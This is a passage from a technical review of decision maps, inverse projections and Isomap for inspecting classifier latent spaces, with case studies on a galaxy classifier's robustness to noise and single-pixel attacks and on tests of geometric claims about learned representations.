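In one demonstration, Yang and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels. These images stayed in their original territory through the early and middle stages of training, and moved to the territory of their assigned label only towards the end.

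On samples of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, their method took 20 seconds to fit, while DeepView took 1,305 seconds. They also report that DeepView hardly preserved the classifier's predictions after a round trip, which conflicts with the high scores reported by Schulz and colleagues. The two groups used different networks and sample sizes, so anyone using these methods should repeat the round-trip test on their own classifier.

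### Which projection and which inverse

Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues compared 28 projections, including Isomap with seven neighbours and landmark Isomap with eight. They used two versions of Fashion-MNIST, one with all ten classes and one with only T-shirts and ankle boots, which a flat boundary can separate. The classifiers were logistic regression, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a convolutional network.

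Wang and Telea (2025) report in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* that t-SNE and UMAP were the best choices in a related 2019 comparison of 28 projections, all inverted with iLAMP. In such comparisons, people judge the maps by eye against what is known about the classifier. The comparisons favour projections that give clean class regions, which is a different aim from preserving distances along a surface.

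Wang and Telea measured the inverses on five data sets of 5,000 points each. The table shows two of their results for MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The error is the mean squared distance between an image and its copy after a round trip. The dimension is an estimate of how many directions the returned images vary in locally. For the original images, this estimate was 20.0. SDBM is another autoencoder method, and iMDS is an inverse designed for multidimensional scaling (MDS).

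| Projection and inverse | Error | Dimension after the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP with NNInv | 0.037 | 4.7 |
| SDBM | 0.053 | 2.5 |
| DeepView | 0.029 | 7.6 |
| UMAP with iLAMP or RBF | 0 | 20.0 |
| MDS with iMDS | 619,000 | 28.7 |

The errors for iLAMP and RBF are zero because both methods are designed to return every plotted point exactly to its original, so only new points can test their accuracy across the map. The images iMDS returned were basically noise.

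### A decision map is a curved slice

Wang and Telea also examined the background itself. They sent a grid of 500 by 500 pixels back through each inverse and took the 120 nearest neighbours of each returned point. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances of these neighbours along their principal directions, the local dimension is the number of directions that hold at least 1% of the total:

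$$\#\Big\{\, i : \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j} \ge 0.01 \Big\}.$$

A flat sheet scores 2. NNInv and SDBM scored exactly 2 almost everywhere, and DeepView averaged about 2.5. iLAMP and RBF scored much higher close to the dots but about 2 between them. iLAMP also had streaks of high values further out, but these nearly disappeared when Wang and Telea enlarged one such area. iMDS scored high everywhere because its random sampling adds noise to an otherwise flat plane.

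This is mostly because the output of a smooth function of two page coordinates can change in at most two independent directions at any point, so it forms a surface, however many dimensions the latent space has. In the measurements, none of the smooth inverses folds this surface tightly enough to fill much more of the space.

A decision map is therefore a slice along a curved sheet, and its boundary lines show where the sheet crosses the real boundary. Like a flat slice, it can miss the nearest boundary or a neighbouring class, and patches that look separate on the map may join outside the sheet.

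Wang and Telea checked this directly by drawing the sheets and the true class regions in the same three-dimensional picture, using three measurements of iris flowers. A decision tree assigned one class to two separate regions, but none of the six maps showed both. The crumpled sheets of DeepView and iLAMP produced complicated boundaries even for classifiers whose real boundaries were smooth. Wang and Telea therefore recommend smoother inverses, such as NNInv, SDBM and RBF, even if they fit the data less closely.

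A curved sheet also has no constant scale. If neighbouring pixels are 0.2 latent units apart in one part of the map and 2 units apart in another, a gap of five pixels represents 1 unit in the first and 10 in the second. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, propose extra maps that make such problems visible. Three of them show, for each pixel $p$:

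- how much the inverse stretches the page there, measured by the size of the derivative, $\lVert \partial \psi / \partial p \rVert$
- the distance from $\psi(p)$ to the nearest decision boundary in the full space
- the distance from $\psi(p)$ to the nearest training example

*ShapDBM* (2026) describes the points that an inverse projection creates as consistent with the distribution of the data. The last of these maps can be used to check that description. On MNIST, Machado and colleagues found areas where the classifier was highly confident even though the points were far from any training image. Distance to the decision boundary also varied in ways that the confidence and the coloured regions did not show.

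### Islands

An island is a small patch of one class inside another. Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues distinguish three explanations:

- The projection put dissimilar points together, so the island does not exist in the original space.
- Similar points really do belong to different classes, and the classifier has learned this correctly.
- The classifier has made a mistake on points that resemble their neighbours.

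If the island contains dots, the first check is to find their nearest neighbours in the latent space. If those neighbours are scattered over other parts of the map, the projection has probably misplaced the dots. If the neighbours lie in the surrounding patch, the true labels show whether the classifier is right about the island.

An island without dots depends entirely on the inverse. It deserves little trust if the inverse stretches the page heavily there, if its latent points are far from all embeddings, or if it disappears with a different inverse. Another check is to draw a flat slice through the latent point at the island's centre.

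A linear head's class regions are convex, so an island on the map is never an isolated region in the latent space. For example, suppose the sheet has height $4 - a^2 - b^2$ at position $(a, b)$, and the head predicts class 2 above a height of 3 and class 1 below it. The map shows a disc of class 2 with radius 1, surrounded by class 1. The real boundary is flat, and the island appears only because a bump in the sheet crosses it.

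Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues remove badly projected points before fitting the inverse, which reduces small islands and jagged edges. This might also remove a real island, so the cleaned map should be compared with the original.

### The case for decision maps

The sheet behind a decision map passes near many embeddings, whereas a flat slice through one embedding in 256 dimensions passes close to few others. The map therefore shows how the head classifies the parts of the space that the data occupy. Wang and Telea also cite a study that found two decision-map methods quite robust to small changes in the training set.

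Schulz and colleagues trained a Fashion-MNIST classifier with a backdoor that made it classify bags as trousers if they had a small pattern in one corner. The classifier was 90% accurate on clean test images, which gave little sign of the backdoor. They mapped 600 test images, 20 of which contained a backdoor pattern, and noticed that some trousers were unexpectedly close to bags. When they used the inverse projection to generate images for that area, the images showed bags with the pattern. The map could reveal the backdoor because the sample included images that triggered it.

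Machado and colleagues used maps to find areas where a classifier was easy to change, measuring this sensitivity by the gradient of a class's logit. Adding 10 mislabelled examples from a sensitive area to 5,000 training images visibly altered the MNIST map, while adding 100 from an insensitive area barely did. For a linear head, the logit's gradient is the same everywhere, so a map of it would be one solid colour.

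They also suggest checking new training data for sabotage by looking for points that lie suspiciously close to decision boundaries. The map helps a person notice a group of such points, but the evidence is their distance from the boundary in the full latent space, which a program can calculate without a map.

Wang (2025), in *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models*, reports that decision maps helped geologists interpret a classifier of mineral deposits. He acknowledges that existing maps cover only a small part of the data space, and proposes an inverse projection that lets the user move the mapped surface to explore more of it, though each view still shows only one surface. *LCIP* (2026) presents this approach for images.

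### Making a decision map from an Isomap

Isomap can place new embeddings on an existing map, but it has no built-in way to turn a position back into an embedding. NNInv and iLAMP can fill this gap because they work with any projection:

1. Fit the Isomap and test its graph for short circuits and bridges.
2. Fit an inverse to the pairs of map positions and embeddings.
3. Place some new embeddings on the map, send them back through the inverse, and record the error and how often the predicted class changes.
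4. Send every pixel back, run the head and colour the map.
5. Fade the pixels whose latent points are far from all embeddings.

Wang and Telea tested inverses on UMAP and MDS maps, so their error figures do not measure how well the same inverses work on an Isomap projection.

The colouring is especially unreliable where the projection folds the data. For example, a two-dimensional Isomap of an evenly sampled hollow sphere puts the top and bottom on the same spot. An inverse that minimises squared error maps that spot to the average of the two, which is the centre of the sphere. If the radius is 1, the centre is 1 unit from every embedding, and its colour doesn't show how the head treats the data plotted at that spot.

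A bridge between classes can make the boundary look too far away. In the earlier example of two parallel rows 5 units apart, Isomap laid the rows end to end because one edge joined them at the right. Suppose the decision boundary runs halfway between the rows, and the inverse follows the bridge in a straight line. The embedding at $(0, 0)$ is 2.5 units from the boundary in the latent space but 12.5 units from it on the map. Every colour on that map is correct, and the inverse returns every embedding exactly, so neither test would reveal the error.

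## A full example: a galaxy classifier under noise and single-pixel changes

Ćiprijanović and colleagues published accuracies and latent distances alongside the Isomaps and slices of their galaxy classifier. These numbers support some of what the pictures seem to show, but they are weaker evidence that the classifier became more robust to single-pixel changes.

### The galaxies and the damage

The images of spiral, elliptical and merging galaxies come from IllustrisTNG100, a simulation of the evolving universe, and are made to look like photographs from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels in three colour filters.

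A formula assigned each galaxy's label from two measurements: how unevenly its light is shared among the pixels, and how spread out its brightest parts are. Straight lines on a chart of these measurements separate the classes, so two galaxies on opposite sides of a line can look almost the same. The classes may therefore be connected in the latent space, which would suit Isomap.

The simulation provided 14,312 spirals, 8,151 ellipticals and 2,542 mergers. To balance the classes, Ćiprijanović and colleagues added four flipped or rotated copies of each merger, for a total of 12,710. They then randomly split the images into training (70%), validation (10%) and test (20%) sets. Because they made the copies before the split, about 99% of the mergers in the test set should have another version of the same image in the training set, so the accuracy on mergers is probably too high.

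Each image has a low-noise version, which imitates ten years of observations, and a high-noise version, which imitates one year. A galaxy's signal grows in proportion to exposure time, while random noise grows only with the square root of exposure time, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 3.2 times lower in the one-year images.

The other kind of damage is a change to a single pixel, which a cosmic ray, a faulty detector or image compression could cause. The study uses a deliberate attack to stand in for these accidents. A search program tries many pixel changes, keeps those that most increase the score of a wrong class, and repeats this for up to 80 rounds. Because the attack searches for the most harmful change, its success rate greatly overstates how often a random error would change a prediction.

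### Training with and without domain adaptation

The main network, ResNet18, had about 11.2 million parameters, and a smaller one, ConvNet, had about 1.2 million. Both had a 256-dimensional latent space. Ćiprijanović and colleagues trained each network twice, once in the ordinary way on low-noise images and once with domain adaptation.

Domain adaptation prepares a network for a second kind of data that has no labels. During training, it adds a penalty that is large when the two kinds of data have different distributions in the latent space.

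Here the second kind of data was the high-noise images, and the training objective was

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{MMD}},$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss on labelled low-noise images. The penalty $L_{\text{MMD}}$, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average of

$$k(a, a') + k(b, b') - 2\,k(a, b), \qquad k(z, z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

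over low-noise embeddings $a, a'$ and high-noise embeddings $b, b'$. The study combined several widths $\sigma$. The penalty is close to zero if noisy embeddings are as similar to low-noise ones as each kind is to itself.

Ćiprijanović and colleagues warn that this penalty ignores classes. It could be low even if noisy spirals landed among low-noise ellipticals, as long as the two overall distributions matched.

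### The Isomaps

The two-dimensional Isomaps, one for each training method, show 250 random test objects, with filled circles for low-noise images and empty circles for high-noise ones. The colours show the class the network predicted. Each map was fitted separately, so axes and positions are not comparable between maps.

With ordinary training, the low-noise images formed three clear groups, while the noisy images clustered near the mergers. With domain adaptation, the noisy images also separated into three groups, which overlapped well with the low-noise images of the same predicted class.

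Ćiprijanović and colleagues report that 88% of the noisy images on the first map were incorrectly classified as mergers. This figure must include real mergers that the network classified correctly. If 88% of the predictions were wrong, accuracy would be at most 12%, but ResNet18 scored 43% on the full noisy test set. Mergers make up 36% of the data, so a network that classifies 88% of the images as mergers can have an accuracy of up to 48%.

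An accuracy of 43% is still very poor, since calling every galaxy a spiral would score 41%. A plausible explanation, based on the Isomap, is that noise moved spirals and ellipticals into the part of the latent space that the network assigns to mergers.

The neat groups are less informative because the points are coloured by predicted class, which hides the classifier's errors. After ordinary training, ResNet18 misclassified 28% of the low-noise images, yet those images also formed three neat groups. With domain adaptation, the classifier still misclassified about a third of the noisy images.

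The paper also doesn't fully specify the neighbourhood graph. It used scikit-learn and describes the library's "auto" option as choosing the best way to construct the graph. That option selects the algorithm for finding neighbours or paths, not the number of neighbours, $K$. The paper gives neither $K$ nor the number of separate pieces in the graph, so readers can't tell whether a few bridges between pieces determined the layout.

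Three-dimensional Isomaps of 200 test points gave the same impression. With ordinary training, the noisy images occupied a small region away from most of the low-noise ones, and with adaptation the two sets followed the same trend. Ćiprijanović and colleagues drew a coloured surface through each set of points. These surfaces make the trend easier to see, but they also cover regions with no data.

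### The slices

The slices are the church window plots described earlier, with the pixel change along the horizontal axis and the added noise along the vertical axis. The main example is centred on a low-noise image of a spiral galaxy. After ordinary training, the pixel change moved the image into the elliptical region and the noise moved it into the merger region. After domain adaptation, the noisy version stayed in the spiral region, but the pixel change still moved the image into the elliptical region.

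Further slices, including examples from the other classes, showed a similar improvement. For these, Ćiprijanović and colleagues chose low-noise images that the network had classified correctly and on which the pixel attack had succeeded. The adapted network also classified the noisy version of each of these images correctly, but it was correct on only 66% of the noisy test set. The slices therefore illustrate successful adaptation but don't show how often it failed.

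They also cannot show whether the boundary moved further away, because the axes of each slice have their own scale.

The shape of the regions depends on the head. *Robustness of deep learning algorithms in astronomy* (Ćiprijanović, Perdue and colleagues, 2021), a shorter paper on the same experiment, states that only the three-neuron output layer follows ResNet18's 256-dimensional layer. This suggests a linear head, which would give straight boundaries. The longer paper is less clear, because it describes the part of the network used to colour the slices as a 256-dimensional layer and the output layer.

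If this meant that embeddings passed through another 256-dimensional layer first, the head might not be linear. That reading can't apply to the ConvNet slices, because the ConvNet's 256-dimensional layer takes 4,608 inputs and cannot accept an embedding. Its published list of layers also shows no activation function between the embedding and the output layer. For ResNet18, neither description rules out a ReLU there. If there is one and the slices use the values before it, the boundaries can bend. Anyone computing exact boundary distances should first check the head in the published code.

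### The numbers beside the pictures

To measure how far damage moved the embeddings, Ćiprijanović and colleagues attacked 150 test images. They calculated distances for the images on which the attack succeeded under both training methods, which were 136 for ResNet18 and 134 for ConvNet.

| Measure | ResNet18, ordinary | ResNet18, adapted | ConvNet, ordinary | ConvNet, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
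| Accuracy, low noise | 72% | 82% | 70% | 69% |
| Accuracy, high noise | 43% | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| Mean distance to noisy version | 20.2 | 29.7 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Mean distance to pixel-changed version | 16.8 | 38.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The accuracies are strong evidence that adaptation helped ResNet18 with noisy images. The test set has about 7,000 images, so sampling error is well below the gain of 23 percentage points. ConvNet gained less, and its accuracy on low-noise images fell slightly.

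The mean distance from an image to its pixel-changed version grew by a factor of 2.3 in ResNet18. The median also rose, from 16.0 to 35.8, so a few extreme images do not explain the increase. Ćiprijanović and colleagues conclude that the regions of the wrong classes had moved further away, making the network more robust to pixel changes.

### Does a longer distance mean a more robust network?

The distance to a pixel-changed image is not the distance to the decision boundary, because the attack can push an embedding well past it. Suppose the head is linear, the correct class leads the targeted class by $m_0$ in logits before the attack, and the targeted class leads by $m_1$ afterwards. The boundary between them then lies at a fraction

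$$\frac{m_0}{m_0 + m_1}$$

of the way along the displacement. With $m_0 = 3$ and $m_1 = 1$, a displacement of 16.8 crosses the boundary after 12.6 units. With $m_0 = 3$ and $m_1 = 6$, a displacement of 38.1 crosses it after 12.7. In this example the average displacement more than doubles, yet the boundary has hardly moved.

The longer displacement could even be a bad sign. Both networks faced the same one-pixel attack, so changing a single pixel moved an embedding more than twice as far after adaptation. A boundary twice as far away offers no extra protection if the same attack also moves the embedding twice as far. Robustness depends on how the displacement compares with the distance to the boundary, and the published figures include only the displacement.

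Displacement alone is hard to interpret. After adaptation, noise caused far fewer errors, but the distance between low-noise and noisy versions rose by 47%. Ćiprijanović and colleagues explain that ordinary training had put the noisy images close to the merger region, and adaptation spread them across all three classes. They caution that the distance may not grow on other data or in other networks. If noisy images started far from the low-noise ones, adaptation would bring them closer.

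Some or all of the growth may also be a change of scale. For any positive number $s$, a linear head satisfies

$$w_k \cdot z + b_k = \frac{w_k}{s} \cdot (s z) + b_k.$$

Multiplying every embedding by $s$ and dividing the head's weights by $s$ leaves every logit unchanged. With $s = 2.27$, the mean distance would rise from 16.8 to 38.1, but the network would make the same predictions and be just as easy to fool.

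There are several reasons to suspect such a change. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, was 0.001 for ordinary training but 0.0001 with adaptation. Weaker decay allows larger weights, which can produce larger embeddings. Ćiprijanović and colleagues say that adaptation let ResNet18 train longer, and embeddings can keep growing as training continues. If the widths $\sigma$ in the MMD penalty were fixed, spreading all the embeddings far apart would also reduce the penalty, because every $k$ would be close to zero.

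The published distances don't determine how large this effect was. If the whole latent space had expanded by a factor of 1.47, that would explain the growth in the noise distance, but the pixel distance would still have grown by 54% relative to the rest of the space. If it had expanded by a factor of 2.27, that would explain all the growth in the pixel distance, but the noise distance would have shrunk by 35% relative to the rest of the space.

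Dividing each distance by the average distance between class means would remove a uniform change of scale. The study does not report the distance between class means, but if it averaged 20 units after ordinary training and 45 after adaptation, the pixel displacement would be 0.84 of the class spacing in the first network and 0.85 in the second.

Differences in scale can make latent distance a misleading measure of robustness. After adaptation, ConvNet's mean pixel displacement was only 4.1, about a ninth of ResNet18's. The attack changed 136 of the 150 images for the adapted ResNet18 and at least 134 for the adapted ConvNet, although ConvNet should have been much easier to fool if latent distance measured robustness directly. Ćiprijanović and colleagues rightly advise against comparing distances between the two networks, but the same objection applies to two training runs of one network if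 their scales differ.

The choice of images adds further uncertainty. Of 150 randomly chosen images, the classifier should get about 108 right before the attack if its accuracy is 72%, or about 123 if it is 82%. Yet the attack changed the predictions for 136. Either the sample contained unusually many correctly classified images, or some of the 136 were misclassified before the attack. For those images, the displacement would not measure a move out of the correct class region.

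Some evidence of greater robustness doesn't depend on scale. After adaptation, the search took more rounds to find a harmful pixel, and for 14 images it found none within 80 rounds. Adaptation therefore seems to have made harmful pixels harder to find, though the search still succeeded for 91% of the sample. A fairer comparison would report the success rate after each round for both networks, using only images that both had classified correctly.

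Each training method was run only once, with the same random seed for both. Repeating the training with other seeds would show how much the distances vary by chance.

### SIDDA: Isomaps with silhouette scores

Pandya, Patel, Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2025) trained every network in *SIDDA* with three seeds. Their method replaces the MMD penalty with the Sinkhorn divergence, which is based on how far one set of embeddings must move to match the other. It also adjusts the balance between this penalty and the classification loss during training.

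They tested it on five collections of images:

- simple shapes with and without noise
- simulated stars and galaxies with and without noise
- MNIST-M, which has handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, with added noise or blur
- real galaxies in six classes, from an older and a newer set of sky surveys
- satellite images of seven kinds of scene, taken in visible light and by radar

For each collection, they compared an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) with $D_4$, a network designed to account for the rotations and reflections of a square.

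On the real galaxies, SIDDA raised accuracy on the newer surveys from 70.7% to 77.5% for the CNN and from 79.5% to 83.1% for $D_4$. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.5 to 2.3 points. If accuracy varied about as much across seeds in the 2021 study, ResNet18's 23-point gain was probably not due to chance. This comparison doesn't support the same conclusion about the latent distances.

Pandya and colleagues pair Isomaps with silhouette scores for noisy MNIST-M. In the table, "clean" means without added noise.

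| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Silhouette, clean | Silhouette, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 95.6% | 68.3% | 0.193 | −0.054 |
| CNN with SIDDA | 95.3% | 76.2% | 0.336 | 0.115 |
| $D_4$ | 97.3% | 70.3% | 0.274 | −0.025 |
| $D_4$ with SIDDA | 97.5% | 87.6% | 0.402 | 0.198 |

The Isomaps and scores broadly agree. Without adaptation, the classes overlapped heavily in the middle of the Isomaps, more so for the CNN, and both silhouette scores on noisy data were slightly negative. With SIDDA, the classes moved apart around the edge of the maps and all four scores rose. $D_4$ with SIDDA had the clearest clusters and the highest scores.

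Some overlap remained in the middle, especially for the CNN. This is only weak evidence that the digits overlap in the latent space, because a flat map can't keep ten equidistant classes equally far apart and crowds some of them together.

Silhouette scores are a poor guide to accuracy on clean images. There, SIDDA raised the CNN's silhouette from 0.193 to 0.336, but the CNN's accuracy fell slightly. The adapted CNN also had a higher silhouette than the unadapted $D_4$, although it made more mistakes. On noisy images, the four networks rank in the same order by silhouette as by accuracy.

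The silhouette has an advantage over raw distance because it is a ratio, so a uniform change of scale cancels out. The scale seems to have changed in these experiments. SIDDA sets one of its parameters to 5% of the largest distance between a clean and a noisy embedding in each batch, with a minimum of 0.01. For the CNN on noisy MNIST-M, this parameter fell towards its minimum during training, which corresponds to a largest distance of about 0.2. Matching the two distributions would not shrink the distance that far alone, because different digits would still be apart. The embeddings as a whole must have moved closer together, and the CNN still became more accurate on noisy images. In the 2021 study, accuracy improved while distances grew.

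The paper's definition of the silhouette score does not specify whether distances are measured in the 256-dimensional latent space or in the Isomap projection. If they are measured in the projection, the agreement between the projection and the score is much less informative, because both would contain the same distortions.

An Isomap can make a network's features look worse than they are, as the satellite images show. None of their Isomaps had well-defined clusters, which Pandya and colleagues suggest can indicate that the networks had learned poor features. Yet $D_4$ without adaptation classified 88.7% of the visible-light test images correctly, so its features evidently separated most of those scenes, even if a flat map did not show it. Its accuracy on radar images was only 45.3%, which SIDDA raised to 48.1%.

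### A number for the overlap

Computing silhouette scores separately for clean and noisy images does not test whether the two sets match. Noisy 3s could form a tight cluster on top of clean 8s, and both scores would still be high.

In *From Simulations to Surveys*, Brauer, Dash and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap between simulated and real galaxies more directly. They trained networks on labelled images of simulated galaxies and tested them on real ones. Alongside a picture of the latent space, they reported the AUC, a score for how well simulated and real embeddings can be told apart, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell from 1.00 before adaptation to about 0.51 afterwards, which is much stronger evidence of mixing than two colours overlapping on a map.

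Brauer and colleagues also divided each embedding by its length before calculating the adaptation penalty, so enlarging all the embeddings could not reduce it. Accuracy on real galaxies rose from 46.8% to 87.3%. But the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged only 0.626 when each class was given equal weight. Spirals dominated the data and irregular galaxies were rare, so overall accuracy was high despite much weaker results on at least one class. Those weaker results remained even though the simulated and real embeddings had become almost impossible to tell apart.

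## Using the pictures to test claims about a classifier

A projection can represent the embeddings accurately and still give no evidence about how the classifier decides. Suppose an Isomap correctly shows that the embeddings of animal photographs run from dark to bright in the latent space. If the classifier's head gives brightness the same weight for every class, moving an embedding from the dark end to the bright end changes no prediction, so the classifier does not use brightness to tell the animals apart.

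Trustworthiness and other measures of map quality compare the map only with the embeddings, so they can't establish a claim about the classifier's decisions. Such a claim also needs evidence from the classifier's head, comparisons with other networks and, if possible, an experiment that moves the embeddings.

### Stating the claim so that it can fail

Suppose an Isomap projection suggests that a ten-class animal classifier places foxes between dogs and cats. This could be a claim about positions, that fox embeddings lie near the route from dogs to cats. It could also be a claim about decisions, that the classifier would label a dog's embedding a fox at some point as it moved gradually towards the cats.

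The detour ratio measures the claim about positions. If $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$ are the mean embeddings of foxes, dogs and cats, it is

$$r = \frac{\lVert \mu_B - \mu_A \rVert + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_C \rVert}{\lVert \mu_B - \mu_C \rVert}.$$

The ratio $r$ is 1 if the fox mean lies on the straight line between the other two, and 2 if all three means are equally far apart. One might decide in advance that the claim fails if $r$ is above 1.5, both on the map and in the latent space. The claim about decisions can be tested with a slice through the three means. It fails if no part of the line from the dog mean to the cat mean is fox-coloured.

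Measuring how far along the dog–cat line the foxes fall is not enough to show whether they lie between dogs and cats. If the three class means are equidistant, the fox mean always falls exactly halfway along the line, even though it is far off to the side.

### Fixing the settings

Four layers, five values of $K$ and three projection methods give 60 possible maps. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing foxes in the middle by accident, the chance of at least one such map would be 95%. The real chance is lower because maps of the same network are not independent, but picking the best map afterwards still makes a weak pattern look strong. Researchers should therefore record the layer, sample, method and pass mark before drawing the map. They can choose $K$ using the checks for short circuits and separate pieces, since these don't depend on where the foxes appear.

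With ten classes, there are also 360 possible claims that one class lies between two others. If somebody first noticed the foxes' position on a map, the test needs new images and preferably a new training run, since new images run through the same network would reproduce any accident of its training.

### Four controls

An untrained network has the same layers but random weights. If foxes have the same detour ratio there, training didn't produce the arrangement.

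The raw inputs may already contain the pattern. For example, foxes could lie between dogs and cats in average colour. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The strongest pattern in its representations of US states reflected how the software splits text into pieces called tokens, and was unrelated to geography. It was strong for states with two-token names, such as West Virginia.

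Labels can be shuffled after training or before it. Shuffling the labels of finished embeddings gives groups with nearly equal means, whose small differences usually point in unrelated directions, so the ratio is typically near 2. Almost any real structure passes this test. Ranking the fox ratio among all 360 triples is stricter because it keeps the classes intact. The other option is to train a new network on shuffled labels. The examples in each class then have nothing in common except their label, so any class that appears between two others is there because of the training or the method of analysis.

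A second training run starts from different random weights. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) points out that models with similar test accuracy may not compute the same function. The foxes may therefore be in a different place after the second run, even if its accuracy is the same.

### Measuring in the full space and moving the embeddings

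Suppose that in the full latent space the fox mean is 12 units from the dog mean and 13 from the cat mean, and the dog and cat means are 20 units apart. The ratio is 25/20 = 1.25, which passes. But the fox mean is 7.5 units away from the dog–cat line, more than a third of the distance between the dog and cat means. If the ratio on the Isomap is 1.03, most of this gap is missing from the map.

The $k^*$ distribution suits claims about clustering, but Kotyan and colleagues acknowledge that it discards absolute distances, so it can't test whether one class is between two others.

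The intervention moves each dog embedding in the direction $\mu_C - \mu_B$ and records the predicted class at each step. Suppose the logits for dog, fox and cat are $(10, 6, 0)$ at the dog mean and $(0, 6, 10)$ at the cat mean. With a linear head, the logits halfway between these means are $(5, 6, 5)$, and fox is highest from 40% to 60% of the way. If the fox logit were 4 at both ends, it would never be the highest, even with the three means in the same places. After full neural collapse, this version of the claim is false for every triple, because the two end classes tie for the highest logit at the midpoint.

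Moving the dog points the same distance in random directions shows whether any move that large makes the classifier label them as foxes. Moving them towards horses shows whether the fox region also lies between dogs and other classes.

| Test | Result | Control or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detour ratio on the Isomap | 1.03 | Fails above 1.5 |
| Detour ratio in the latent space | 1.25 | Fourth lowest of 360 triples |
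| Same, second training run | 1.31 | Fails above 1.5 |
| Same, untrained network | 1.78 | Should be clearly higher than 1.25 |
| Same, raw pixels | 1.71 | Should be clearly higher than 1.25 |
| Same, network trained on shuffled labels | 1.98 | Should be near 2 |
| Dogs classified as foxes halfway to the cats | 124 of 200 | 3 of 200 in random directions, 15 of 200 towards horses |

These results would support both the claim about positions and the claim about decisions. If the ratio for raw pixels had been 1.27, foxes would still lie between dogs and cats, but the network might only be preserving a property of the photographs. If the network had classified only 3 dogs as foxes on the way to the cats, the results would support only the claim about positions.

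Predicted classes are a coarse measure, since the probabilities can change a lot before the top class does. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers a finer one. For Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, it fits one curve through the average activations for related concepts, such as the days of the week, and another through the corresponding output probabilities. It measures the difference between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ by the Hellinger distance,

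$$d_H(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q \rVert.$$

Distances along the two curves correlated strongly. The paper uses PCA to draw the curves in three dimensions but fits the activation curve in 64, so this correlation does not depend on the drawing.

### Neutral between positive and negative

Choi and Weber (2026) tested a claim close to the fox claim in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked language models to name the emotion in Reddit comments, averaged each layer's activations over the text, and kept only the comments the model labelled correctly. For each pair of emotions, they trained a linear classifier on the activations and used its test accuracy as the distance between the two emotions.

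Classical scaling of these distances produced a V-shape, with neutral near the point and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. Psychologists have found a similar shape in people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense emotions are. In one dimension, Isomap straightened the V into a line, and its trustworthiness exceeded classical scaling's by a median of 0.161 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.127 for Mistral-7B. In two or more dimensions, the methods differed by less than 0.03.

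Choi and Weber chose Isomap's neighbourhood size to maximise trustworthiness, which favours Isomap over classical scaling because classical scaling has no such setting. But the same tuning made almost no difference in higher dimensions, so it probably doesn't explain all of Isomap's gain in one dimension.

They also tested the V without relying on its appearance. They rotated and rescaled each layer's two-dimensional map to fit human ratings of emotion words, then repeated the fit 2,000 times with shuffled emotion labels. The real labels fit significantly better than the shuffled ones in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. About two layers in each model would pass at the 5% level by chance. The real labels also fit better in 34 of the 80 layers of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. The result held when they used cosine distances instead of classifier accuracies.

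The V is still a small part of the arrangement. For Gemma's 20 emotions, Choi and Weber report a participation ratio of about 17, which estimates how many dimensions share the variance. Twenty equidistant points would score 19, so most of the emotions are almost equally far apart. The map also describes only the comments that Gemma labelled correctly, about 19% of the total.

They added a vector pointing from anger to joy, or the reverse, to the activations in three layers of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct while it wrote single sentences. Three people rated 80 sentences from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition each came from. Sentences pushed towards joy averaged 7.29 for positive tone, and those pushed towards anger averaged 1.08. This is strong evidence that the direction affects the output.

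The picture is not evidence that neutral lies on the route. If neutral did lie there, a push through it might produce more coherent text than a direct push. For anger, coherence averaged 2.40 with the push through neutral and 2.47 with the direct push, a result Choi and Weber call inconclusive. The test may also have been weak. If the program adds both pushes at the same layer, later layers receive only their sum and never the neutral midpoint.

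Choi and Weber tested their picture against shuffled labels, other distance measures and another model, and it passed each test. The experiment confirmed the joy–anger direction but did not settle the role of the neutral class.

### Comparing training runs on the same plane

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues used slices to test whether retraining a network reproduces its decision boundaries. They trained seven kinds of network three times each and plotted their decision regions on planes in input space, each passing through three CIFAR-10 training images. On a plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the convolutional networks' regions looked alike. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which process images in patches, consistently had an automobile region that the convolutional networks lacked.

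They then replaced visual comparison with a reproducibility score, the share of points on a plane to which two networks assign the same class. Each score is an average over 500 planes, with 2,500 points on each. Two ResNet-18 networks trained with ordinary gradient descent agreed on 83.7% of points, and two vision transformers agreed on 75.1%. If three classes each covered a third of the plane in unrelated positions, two networks would agree on about 33% of points by chance, so both scores show real similarity.

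The score also shows differences between runs that test accuracy does not show. ResNet-18 was 95.3% accurate, so two runs could disagree on at most 9.4% of the test images, but they disagreed on 16.3% of the points on the planes.

For contrast, Somepalli and colleagues drew planes through images with shuffled pixels. The class regions in these planes were smooth and had few features, which suggests that the detailed structure occurs near real images. A slice through arbitrary points could therefore make very different networks look equally simple.

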